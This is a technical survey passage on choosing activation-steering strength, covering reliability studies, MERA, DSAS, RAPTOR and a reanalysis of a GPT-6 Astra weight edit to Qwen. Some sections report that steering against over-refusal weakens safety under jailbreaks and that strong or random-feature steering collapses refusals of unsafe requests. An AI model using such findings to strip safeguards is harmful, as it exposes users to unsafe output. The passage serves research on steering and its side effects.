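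These tests measure a single answer token, so they can't detect damage to longer text. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, some of which do not steer activations, on full replies from two Gemma 2 models. They chose each method's strength on English prompts and kept it for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the 2-billion-parameter model, mean-difference steering increased the target concept about as much in the other languages as in English (0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2), but it damaged the replies more. The loss of relevance to the user's instruction grew from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods listed for that model, 11 reduced relevance more outside English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

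### Later work on the same datasets

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reran the Llama test on 36 of the behaviours at a single strength of 1. About a third of the questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also tried seven kinds of fitting prompt, with different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and a filled-in answer. None was clearly better, though the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions (cosines from 0.07 to 0.86).

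In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis that extends this work, steering moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. The share was 9.5% to 22.5% for the six most steerable datasets and about half for the six least steerable. Too few fitting examples can't be the main cause, because the tests used 250 pairs of examples, and in most datasets vectors from 150 pairs were already almost the same as vectors from 500 (cosine above 0.95).

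In the thesis, vectors from different kinds of prompt mostly succeeded on the same datasets, with correlations often above 0.8. Within a dataset, there was much less overlap in which questions they moved the right way, and some of those correlations were negative. A question that fails with one vector may therefore work with another vector for the same behaviour. Some failures probably come from the vector's direction, so changing its strength would not fix them.

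### How an average hides the items that get worse

In the invented example below, six questions respond to steering in straight lines. The model displays the behaviour when m is above zero.

| Question | m without steering | Change per unit of strength | m at strength 1 | m at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | +4.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | +3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
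| 4 | 1.0 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 6 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0.02 | +1.5 | 1.52 | 3.02 |

At strength 1, the average rises by 1.5 and the number of questions with the desired answer goes from three to five. However, two of the six questions move the wrong way, and question 5, which the model got right without steering, is now wrong. Doubling the strength doubles the average gain, but the number of desired answers falls to four because the answer to question 6 also becomes wrong.

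No fixed strength produces correct answers to all six questions, because question 2 needs a strength above 0.67 and question 5 is answered correctly only below 0.6. Setting the strength separately for each question would solve this, since questions 4, 5 and 6 need no steering.

### Fifty kinds of behaviour

People also steer behaviours that multiple-choice questions about a model's character don't cover. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, including writing in capital letters, talking like a pirate, personality traits, deception and impersonating Marie Curie. They steered at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance.

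Personality traits averaged 90.8, misaligned behaviours such as deception 71.3, personas such as a pirate or a vegan 67.1, and public figures 51.4. Bas and Novak infer that steering brings out dispositions a model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate someone. In their own sweep over strengths, however, personas and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner. Public figures came last in both rankings, so that finding is the most secure. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test whether imitation is hard because of missing knowledge or for other reasons.

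As steering strength increased, the trait score for most behaviours rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. A minority, mainly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering. A single strength for all 50 behaviours would therefore over-steer most of them or under-steer the formatting habits.

The best strength also depended on how many examples went into the vector. Bas and Novak show this for the vegan persona. With few examples the trait score peaked at a low strength, and with more examples it kept growing as they increased the strength towards 10. Sampling noise offers a simple explanation. If each of n independent differences equals the true difference d plus random noise, the average squared length of the fitted vector is

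‖d‖² + s²/n

where s² is the total variance of the noise. Suppose ‖d‖ = 3 and s² = 160. With 10 examples, the vector contains a useful part of length 3 and a noise part of length 4. With 160 examples, the useful part is still 3 but the noise part is only 1. Each unit of strength then gives the same useful push with a quarter of the noise, so the text can tolerate a higher strength. Bas and Novak did find that raw differences shrank as they added examples, which fits this account, but one persona is thin evidence for a general rule.

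### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Predicting from the fitting data whether a vector will work would save a lot of testing. Bas and Novak found essentially no relationship across the 50 behaviours between the separation of positive and negative examples and the trait score after steering (r = −0.045, p = 0.76). By contrast, Braun and colleagues found that separation did predict success.

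The two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak used a raw difference between averages. Braun and colleagues projected the hidden states onto the steering direction and divided the gap between the averages by the spread within each class:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((var⁺ + var⁻)/2)

A gap of 5 with a spread of 10 gives d′ = 0.5, and the classes overlap heavily. A gap of 2 with a spread of 0.5 gives d′ = 4, and they hardly overlap. Judged by the raw gap alone, the first case would wrongly appear better separated.

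Spread is probably not the whole explanation, though, because in Braun's thesis the more steerable datasets also tended to have larger raw differences between paired examples. The studies used different models, behaviours and measures of success. Bas and Novak also describe their separation measure inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. Their null result is good reason to distrust raw separation on its own, but it does not refute d′.

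Braun and colleagues found a second useful predictor, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final steering vector. When the differences point in similar directions, one vector can represent them all, and steering pushes the model the wrong way on fewer questions. Both measures predict how well steering will work across a whole dataset, but not what strength to use for a single question.

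### Refusal rate against strength

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often two small Qwen3 models refused requests as steering towards refusal grew stronger. Their steering vector was a single sparse autoencoder feature rather than a mean difference. Refusals of unsafe requests rose with strength, peaked at about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell to nearly zero at larger strengths.

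The table gives refusal rates without steering and at strengths chosen from the peak range.

| Model and test set | Unsafe requests: before → after | Safe requests: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 59.5% → 76.0% | 4.4% → 9.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 26.3% → 40.1% | 4.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed set | 41.7% → 66.7% | 0.9% → 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% |
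| Qwen3-4B, WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed set | 76.0% → 93.0% | 0.8% → 28.5% |

The steering strength that works best on unsafe requests works poorly on safe ones. XSTest contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, and many of the safe ones sound dangerous. Steering the larger model added 53 correct refusals of unsafe requests and 121 mistaken refusals of safe ones.

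The collapse in refusals at high strength probably reflects incoherent text at least as much as willingness to help. He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and incoherent text contains few of those. Steering with a random feature also cut refusals of unsafe XSTest requests in the larger model, from 68.5% to 2.3%.

Whether the measured effect keeps growing with strength can depend on how broken replies are counted. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compared steering with prompts meant to induce gratitude or a sense of lacking control. The effect of steering moved steadily in the intended direction as strength increased. But the share of usable answers fell to 72% for gratitude and 77% for lack of control at the highest strength, and the results exclude the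 unusable ones. Counting those as failures would lower the end of the curve. The two feelings also needed different strengths. At the lowest strength, steering had less effect than the prompt for gratitude but more for lack of control.

### Damage to related behaviours

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones too, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to reduce this over-refusal and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. In the main results, four of the five methods they tested included refusals of harmful requests in their fitting examples, and the fifth removed the part of its vector that overlapped with genuine refusal. For each method, they chose the strength that best balanced compliance with harmless requests against compliance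 with harmful ones.

These results are for the mean difference. Safety is one minus a harmfulness score from a separate classifier, and jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
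| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Most changes were small on plain harmful requests, but with jailbreaks, safety fell for every method in every model. General knowledge and arithmetic mostly held up, so most of these vectors would have passed the usual checks for side effects.

Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the hidden states, where a jailbreak moves a harmful request towards the region occupied by harmless ones. A vector that increases compliance in that region therefore also increases compliance with the disguised request. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which is only suggestive. The choice of strength probably contributed too, because the validation set contained no jailbreaks to penalise a setting that was too strong. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) also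 reports that testing only on clean prompts often misses failures at a fixed operating point.

### Models that recover while being steered

The effect of a fixed steering strength can also change partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation while the steering continued.

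Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in under 1%, and none of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. Llama-3.3-70B was the only model of its size in the study, so the gap could just as easily come from its training as from its scale. The judge also counted only explicit restarts, so it would miss replies that returned to the topic without one.

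Much of the recovery seems to come from the model responding to its own earlier text. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected course in 7% to 13.5% of cases. But the earlier text did not explain all of the recovery, because steered replies stayed on topic better after a natural correction than after an on-topic opening of the same length.

Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering left nothing to correct and strong steering produced gibberish. McKenzie and colleagues calibrated a separate strength for each feature in the main experiment. When they used one strength for all features, the restart rate peaked at only 2.7%, which they attribute to steering some features too strongly and others too weakly.

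Self-correction can't explain the anti-steerable questions in the earlier surveys, because those tests end after one answer token. It matters more for long replies, where a single score for the whole text can hide a correction partway through. The experiment used deliberately irrelevant topics, so it provides little evidence of how often a model would correct itself when steered towards something useful.

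### Whether another strength would have worked

An item that fails at one strength may have needed stronger steering, weaker steering, no steering at all or a different vector. A survey at a single strength can't distinguish these cases.

Suppose question 5 in the invented table had started at −0.6 instead of 0.6. Its m would still fall by 1 for each unit of strength, so no positive strength could produce the desired answer. A negative strength could, but choosing one requires knowing in advance that this question responds backwards. Tan and colleagues' slopes come closer to identifying such items because they cover seven strengths, but a straight-line fit can miss a narrow range of strengths where steering works.

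To find out how many failing items per-item strength would rescue, researchers have to try many strengths on every item, as Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) do in *Genesis Steering*. The best result for each item is an upper bound on what choosing the strength can achieve with that vector. Without that measurement, the share of items that fail at a fixed strength can't be taken as the share that could be rescued.

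## Setting the strength of each item from a probe's score

Trying many strengths on every item shows how much could be gained by setting the strength per item, but it only works when the right answer to each item is known. A system in use needs a rule that sets the strength from something available before the reply is generated. A probe score is convenient because it varies with the input and takes only one dot product to compute. Two methods, MERA and RAPTOR, calculate the push that brings the score to a chosen value. A third, DSAS, uses the score to scale a chosen push up or down at each token.

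### The smallest push that reaches a threshold

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) introduced MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), which steers a model away from its mistakes. A separate linear probe w at each layer predicts the model's error on a question, defined as one minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

MERA leaves a hidden state alone if its predicted error w·h is at or below a threshold t. If w·h is above t, MERA adds the shortest vector u that brings the prediction down to t, so that w·(h + u) = t. Any u has a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds length without changing the score, so the shortest u has none and equals c w for some number c. Substituting this into the equation gives c‖w‖² = t − w·h, and therefore

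push = ((t − w·h)/‖w‖²) w if w·h > t

push = 0 if w·h ≤ t

The length of the push is (w·h − t)/‖w‖, which is the distance from h to the nearest point with a score of t.

The paper also gives a one-line formula for the strength, max(0, (t − w·h)/‖w‖²), but it has a sign mistake. A risky item, with a predicted error above t, gets no push because the fraction is negative and the maximum is zero. If the predicted error is below t, the fraction is positive and the push raises the predicted error to t. Replacing max with min fixes this. The mistake is probably only in the text, because code that followed the formula would be unlikely to produce the gains in the paper.

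As an example, take w = (0.1, 0.2) and t = 0.3, so that ‖w‖² = 0.05.

| Hidden state | Predicted error | Push | State after the push | Predicted error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.3 | none | (1, 1) | 0.3 |
| (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | (−0.4, −0.8) | (1.6, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| (3, 2) | 0.7 | (−0.8, −1.6) | (2.2, 0.4) | 0.3 |

The second state's push is 4 times as long as w, and the third's is 8 times as long because that state is twice as far above the threshold. Subtracting w once from every state would lower each predicted error by only 0.05.

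Hedström and colleagues apply the rule at every layer and every token. A push at one layer changes the scores at later layers, so those layers may need a smaller push or none. The formula is exact only for a linear probe. If the probe is a small neural network, they suggest replacing w with the gradient of the network's output at h, which gives an approximate answer.

Cheng, Baroni and Alonso had already posed a similar problem in 2024, which was to choose the smallest strength that satisfies a safety threshold. MERA adds a test of whether steering at a given threshold makes the model more accurate.

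### How much improvement MERA requires

To choose t, MERA steers a calibration set at each of 10 candidate thresholds and measures the change in accuracy. A candidate passes only if accuracy rises by more than a margin

b = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2N))

where K is the number of candidates, N is the number of labelled items and δ is the accepted chance of a false result. MERA uses the passing candidate with the largest gain. If none passes, it does not steer on that task at all, which Hedström and colleagues call abstention.

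The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If N independent values all lie between 0 and 1, their average differs from the true mean by more than b with probability at most 2e^(−2Nb²). Testing K thresholds creates K chances of a false gain, so each test gets an equal share, δ/K, of the accepted risk δ. Setting 2e^(−2Nb²) equal to δ/K and solving for b gives the formula above.

With 10 candidates, 99% confidence and 500 labelled items, b is about 0.087. Measured accuracy must therefore rise by 8.7 percentage points, a net gain of 44 correct answers, before MERA acts.

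Even this margin is too small for the guarantee in the paper. The proof in the appendix assumes that each item contributes a value between 0 and 1, as accuracy does. But a change in accuracy can be −1, when steering turns a right answer into a wrong one. The range from −1 to 1 is twice as wide, so the margin must be twice as large.

| Labelled items | Margin in the paper | Margin for changes from −1 to 1 |
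|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.7 points | 17.4 points |
| 2,000 | 4.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points | 3.9 points |

With the paper's margin, the corrected inequality gives an upper bound above 1 on the chance of a false result, so it guarantees nothing. The real risk is probably much lower, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which steering changes nearly every answer and helps about as often as it harms.

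A test that counts only the changed answers could accept a much smaller gain. Suppose steering corrects 10 of 500 answers and makes no correct answers wrong. If steering were equally likely to help or harm, the probability that all ten changes would be corrections is 1 in 1,024. Multiplying by 10 to account for the ten candidates gives just under 1%, so this test would accept the 2-point gain at the same confidence, while MERA would reject it.

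Hedström and colleagues suggest another way to make the test less strict, which is to choose the threshold on one part of the calibration data and test it on the rest. With 500 items, this makes the test stricter under Hoeffding's inequality, because testing a single threshold on half of them requires a margin of 10.3 points by the paper's formula. Splitting the data helps only when combined with a sharper test.

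### Results for MERA

Hedström and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, six models in all, with 1 to 3 billion parameters each. The five tasks were yes-or-no questions, spam detection, sentiment, and two sets of MMLU questions, high-school and professional. They read the model's answer both from its prediction at the last token of the prompt and from the first generated token that matched a valid answer. This gives 60 results for each method.

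When steering raises accuracy, its score is the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 removes half of the errors and scores +0.5. When steering lowers accuracy, the score is negative and equals the share of the original accuracy lost, so a drop from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5.

| Task | Results above zero | Results at 0.00 | Results below zero | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
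| Yes-or-no questions | 8 | 4 | 0 | +0.53 |
| Spam detection | 7 | 5 | 0 | +0.87 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 6 | 0 | +0.70 |
| MMLU, high school | 1 | 9 | 2 | +0.33 |
| MMLU, professional | 2 | 10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Total | 24 | 34 | 2 | |

MERA improved 24 of the 60 results, and 34 were at 0.00. MERA probably abstained in most of those 34 cases, though a very small effect would also round to 0.00. The other two results were losses of only −0.01. They are still surprising, since MERA should have used a threshold only if it produced a gain of several points on the calibration set.

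Fixed-strength steering was much more erratic. With the weights of a logistic probe as the steering vector, scores ranged from −1.00, a complete loss of accuracy, to +0.88. Applying MERA's rule to the same type of probe removed every loss but also most of the gains, leaving six results above zero and 54 at 0.00. Some of the rows for these other methods may contain copying errors, because three pairs of rows are identical in every figure, including one pair from two different tasks.

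The comparison does not isolate the value of per-item strength. Only MERA could abstain. It also had a calibrated threshold, whereas the fixed probe directions used the raw weights, which are several times too short in the two-dimensional example above. MERA acted at all layers, but the fixed mean-difference vector acted at only one. A fair test would calibrate one fixed strength on the same data, with the same option to abstain.

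A steered model can also gain accuracy just by giving the more common answer more often, because some of the datasets have far more examples of one answer than of the other. Hedström and colleagues suggest calibrating on F1 score, which penalises a model for neglecting the rarer answer. They also warn that steering for one task may harm general abilities, but they did not test this.

### A gate at every token

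Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, start from a steering method that already works and fit a gate that decides how much of it each token receives. The method, known as DSAS, comes from Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. The gate is a logistic probe at each layer,

g = σ(θ·h + b)

where θ is a vector of weights and b is a constant. It returns a number between 0 and 1. If T(h) is the hidden state after ordinary steering, DSAS replaces h with

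(1 − g) h + g T(h)

For a plain steering vector, T(h) = h + a v, so the result is h + g a v. The per-item strength is g a, which cannot exceed a. MERA's strength has no such limit and keeps growing with the predicted error.

Fitting uses three small sets of sentences. In the toxicity experiments, these were a source set of 32 toxic sentences, a target set of 32 non-toxic ones, and a control set of another 32 non-toxic ones. The steering method learns to move from source to target, and the gate learns to tell source from control. The control set represents everything that steering should leave alone. If the target is narrow, such as a few standard refusals, the control set has to be much broader, or the gate will have no examples of ordinary text to protect.

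The researchers fit the gate in four steps:

1. Run the model without steering and average the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence, since nobody has labelled the individual tokens as toxic or harmless.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the averages vary most, and keep the first five.
3. Fit a logistic regression on those five coordinates, then convert its weights back into one vector θ in the original space.
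4. Estimate the classifier's accuracy by cross-validation, and if it is below a chosen limit, leave that layer unsteered.

Overfitting is a serious risk with only 64 sentences. PCA limits it by leaving the classifier six numbers to fit, a weight for each of the five coordinates and a constant.

The gate adds 2d + 2 arithmetic operations per token at each layer, where d is the length of the hidden state. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 entries and 32 layers, that would be about 262,000 operations per token, compared with billions for the model itself. The measured delay is larger than the operation count suggests because each layer needs an extra step, which took between 26 and 86 microseconds. In two Qwen 2.5 models, text generation was 2% to 6% slower with the gate than with ungated mean-difference steering.

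### What the gate reads in use

The data the gate is applied to differs from the data it was fitted on in two ways. First, the gate is fitted on sentence averages but applied to single tokens, which vary much more. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and θ·h + b is 9 for one toxic token and −1 for each of the others. The sentence average is 0, so the gate is 0.5. When the gate is applied to each token, the toxic one gets almost 1, as intended, but each of the nine harmless ones still gets 0.27, more than a quarter of the full push.

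The wider spread of single tokens also affects the overall strength, which DSAS users still have to choose. In Gemma 2 2B, the distance between the average toxic token and the average non-toxic token was 2.84 times the distance between the corresponding sentence averages. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore recommend an overall strength above 1, even for steering methods designed to work at 1.

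The second mismatch is that the gate is trained on unsteered hidden states but applied to states already steered at earlier layers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reply that a state already pushed away from toxicity gets a lower gate value and therefore less steering, and that all their results include this effect. A version of the gate they trained with steering active did about as well as the original. This is reassuring about the overall results, but the new version also drops PCA and relearns the steering function, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mismatch. The new version also still uses sentence averages.

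The trained version shows why the control set is necessary. When the researchers trained the gate only to move toxic text towards the target, it stayed near 1 for every input, because steering harmless text carried no penalty. They fixed this by adding a penalty on the squared change in the control set's averages.

The gate's value is the probability that a text is toxic, which is not the same as how much steering the text needs. For example, a mild insult with a toxicity probability of 1 gets full-strength steering, while a vicious but unfamiliar threat with a probability of 0.5 gets half. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that the gate's probabilities are well calibrated on held-out data, but this tests whether the gate recognises toxicity, not whether it sets the right strength.

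### Comparisons with CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer

The toxicity experiments compare each steering method with and without the gate. The methods are mean-difference steering, inference-time intervention and LinEAS, which learns to rescale and shift each coordinate of the hidden state so that toxic inputs resemble non-toxic ones. Overall strength ranged from 0 to 10. The experiments measured toxicity with a separate classifier on prompts designed to provoke it, and side effects with MMLU and with perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on Wikipedia text.

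They also ran three other conditional methods, which were MERA (adapted to toxicity), conditional activation steering (CAST) and AlphaSteer. CAST compares the hidden state with a stored condition vector and steers at a fixed strength only if the two are similar enough. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that turns each hidden state into its own steering vector, under a constraint meant to leave harmless inputs almost unchanged. For a hidden state with d entries, the matrix has about d² parameters (nearly 17 million when d is 4,096), so it can easily overfit a small dataset.

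The table gives the lowest toxicity, in percent, that each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Mean difference | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Mean difference with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
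| Inference-time intervention with gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Adding the gate reduced toxicity in all nine pairs, by 1 to 6 points. This is better evidence than MERA's own comparison, because each pair uses the same steering method with and without the gate, and both versions can use their best overall strength. The researchers chose the settings in the table on the same tests that produced the scores, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

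Gating's advantage over other conditional methods is less consistent. The best gated method came first in every model, but in the larger Qwen model CAST beat the gated versions of inference-time intervention and LinEAS. MERA did about as well as ungated mean-difference steering in all three models. It was also the method used furthest from its original purpose, since Hedström and colleagues designed it to reduce errors on questions with known answers.

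These tests mostly measure how well a gate tells toxic prompts apart from encyclopedia text and exam questions. The main comparison doesn't include the same gate rounded to 0 or 1, so it can't show that varying the strength works better than switching steering on and off.

A smaller demonstration shows the benefit of leaving unrelated text alone. The researchers steered Qwen away from bananas, using 32 sentences about bananas as the source set. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model with ungated mean-difference steering started writing about computer code. With the gate, and at twice the overall strength, it continued the story about an old man and his children. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model avoided the fruit, but part of its reply was a garbled passage about numbered files. Even with the gate, strong steering can still spoil the text it is applied to.

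### A target probability at each layer

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic probe at every layer in the usual way, tuning the penalty separately for each layer. It then converts the probe's weights back to the original units and scales them to length 1 to get the steering vector v.

For the strength, they borrow a rule from an earlier method called GCAV. The user picks a target probability p₀, such as 0.9 for "this text is sarcastic". The probe's logit for a hidden state is z = w·h + b, and the logit of the target is z₀ = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)). Adding a v raises z by a‖w‖, so the smallest sufficient strength at that layer is

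a = max(0, (z₀ − z)/‖w‖) to add the concept

a = min(0, (z₀ − z)/‖w‖) to remove it

The removal rule is MERA's formula in different units. It also has the min that MERA's one-line version should have.

Each layer has its own probe, so the same input can get a different strength at each layer. The rule sets no upper limit on the strength, and a small ‖w‖ can make it very large. The penalty directly affects the strength because it shrinks w.

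A heavier penalty when fitting a probe might shrink all its weights and its constant by the same factor. The probe would still rank every example in the same order and have the same decision boundary, but its probabilities would be less extreme.

| Size of weights | Probe's logit z | Strength for a target of 0.5 | Strength for a target of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
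| 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 12.0 |

The strength needed to reach a probability of 0.9 grows almost sixfold, even though the hidden state, the steering direction and the strength needed to reach the decision boundary (a probability of 0.5) stay the same. A few layers with small weights can therefore give the distribution of strengths a long upper tail. Gao and colleagues choose the penalty by validation accuracy, which does not depend on the size of the weights in this example. A practical system would need a separate limit on the push, such as a fraction of the hidden state's norm.

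Gao and colleagues measured the quality of the probes on six models and six datasets, including hate speech and sarcasm. At the best layer, average accuracy was 86.6%, about 3 points above the same type of probe without a tuned penalty and 4 points above the mean difference. For three of the models, they also refitted the probes 20 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the data. The tuned probes' directions were more stable than those of the untuned probes (a median similarity of 0.90 against 0.81), but less stable than the mean difference. These tests measure detection and stability rather than steering. The paper's evidence on steering is mostly qualitative, so it leaves the value of the strength rule largely untested.

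### Why reaching the target score proves little

MERA and RAPTOR choose the push so that the probe returns the target score. In the two-dimensional example, every pushed state therefore has a predicted error of exactly 0.3, and this would be true even if w were a random vector unrelated to the model's errors. Checking the probe again at the same layer only tests whether the push was calculated correctly.

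A linear probe measures only one component of the hidden state h. Suppose a model answers wrongly whenever the second entry of h is large, and the first entry tends to be large on the same questions. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) would predict errors well. Steering along w would lower the predicted error to any target without changing the second entry or the model's answers. Steering can also fail when the probe has found the right information but later layers don't use it in that form, as in Billa's tests on Gemma 2 2B. Probe-gated steering has failed on medical questions, too.

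The model's response can also change in kind as steering gets stronger. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Any linear probe's score changes at a constant rate as the strength increases, so it can't show where one behaviour gives way to the next. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third. The vectors were trained specifically to produce these effects, so the results show that the effects are possible, but not that ordinary mean-difference vectors have them.

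A convincing test has to measure the behaviour with something other than the probe that set the strength. MERA's calibration uses the accuracy of the answers, and the DSAS experiments use a separate toxicity classifier. A random vector that gives pushes of the same length is a useful control, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

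In November 2026, a widely read experiment that began as an edit to a model's weights turned out to involve steering with a per-token strength. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

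Most of the gain came from making Qwen loop less often. With its long-form thinking mode on, Qwen often repeats the same lines until it runs out of tokens. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that this happened on 93% of the problems before the edit and 33% after it. With thinking mode off, the unedited model already scored 44% to 52%. Similar edits to Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

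Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, worked out what the edit does. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. The mean difference between their hidden states, scaled to length 1, gave a direction v associated with looping. This is an ordinary steering vector, fitted on very few examples.

Astra then changed the last weight matrix of the feed-forward network in layers 15 and 19. The output of that network is a sum Σ mⱼ cⱼ, where the cⱼ are the columns of the matrix and the mⱼ are the network's internal activations for the current token. The part of column cⱼ that points towards looping is (v·cⱼ) v. Astra subtracted k times this part from selected columns, which changes the output by

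−k Σ mⱼ (v·cⱼ) v

with the sum over the edited columns. This is the same as adding a v to the hidden state, with a strength

a = s·m

where s holds the fixed numbers −k (v·cⱼ) for the edited columns and zeros elsewhere. The vector s works like the weights of a probe, and its score sets the strength at each token. With k = 6 and two edited columns whose v·cⱼ are 0.5 and 0.2, a token with activations of 1 and 0 gets a strength of −3. A token with activations of 0.1 and 0.5 gets −0.9.

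*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026), by four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reaches the same conclusion. It describes the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) had already described this wider family, in which the push is a linear function of the hidden state instead of a constant vector. Strictly, Astra's strength is linear in m, the feed-forward network's internal activations, which are a nonlinear function of the hidden state.

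Unlike MERA's edit, Astra's has no threshold below which the push is zero, so it also pushes tokens in productive passages if they activate the edited columns. Astra limited this by editing only the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to the looping direction on looping text. In its trials on practice problems, removing the looping part from every column (k = 1) raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and k = 3 raised it to 48%. Using k = 6 on the selected columns gave 55%, while a random direction gave 12.5%. Each trial used a fresh batch of problems, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

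Astra spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the value of k. Barry replaced that search with linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. Barry solved for the smallest s that pushed looping tokens away from looping by at least a set amount while leaving productive tokens almost alone. This amounts to fitting a probe on labelled tokens, with the size of the push built into the labels. In Barry's tests, the resulting edit matched Astra's on MATH-500, scoring 51.7% against 50.9% for Astra's, and changed about one eighth as many weights. ZhiW also reports that training s while keeping Astra's direction improved the results further. Both findings suggest that Astra's per-token strengths worked well, but that other choices can work at least as well.

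In the San Diego group's tests, a direction from Astra's short invented texts worked substantially better than one from Qwen's real looping output. Barry also found that invented texts worked better, but by a smaller margin, with a vector from real output scoring 47.8%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, notes that Astra made the edit by writing Python programs, not by reading the raw weights. Together with the reanalysis, this makes the Qwen result look like a competent use of known steering methods.

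The strength may not need to vary from token to token. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to find small weight edits that also stop the loops. The edits concentrated on channels in the first three layers whose values hardly change between tokens, so an edit confined to those channels acts like adding a constant vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of such an edit.

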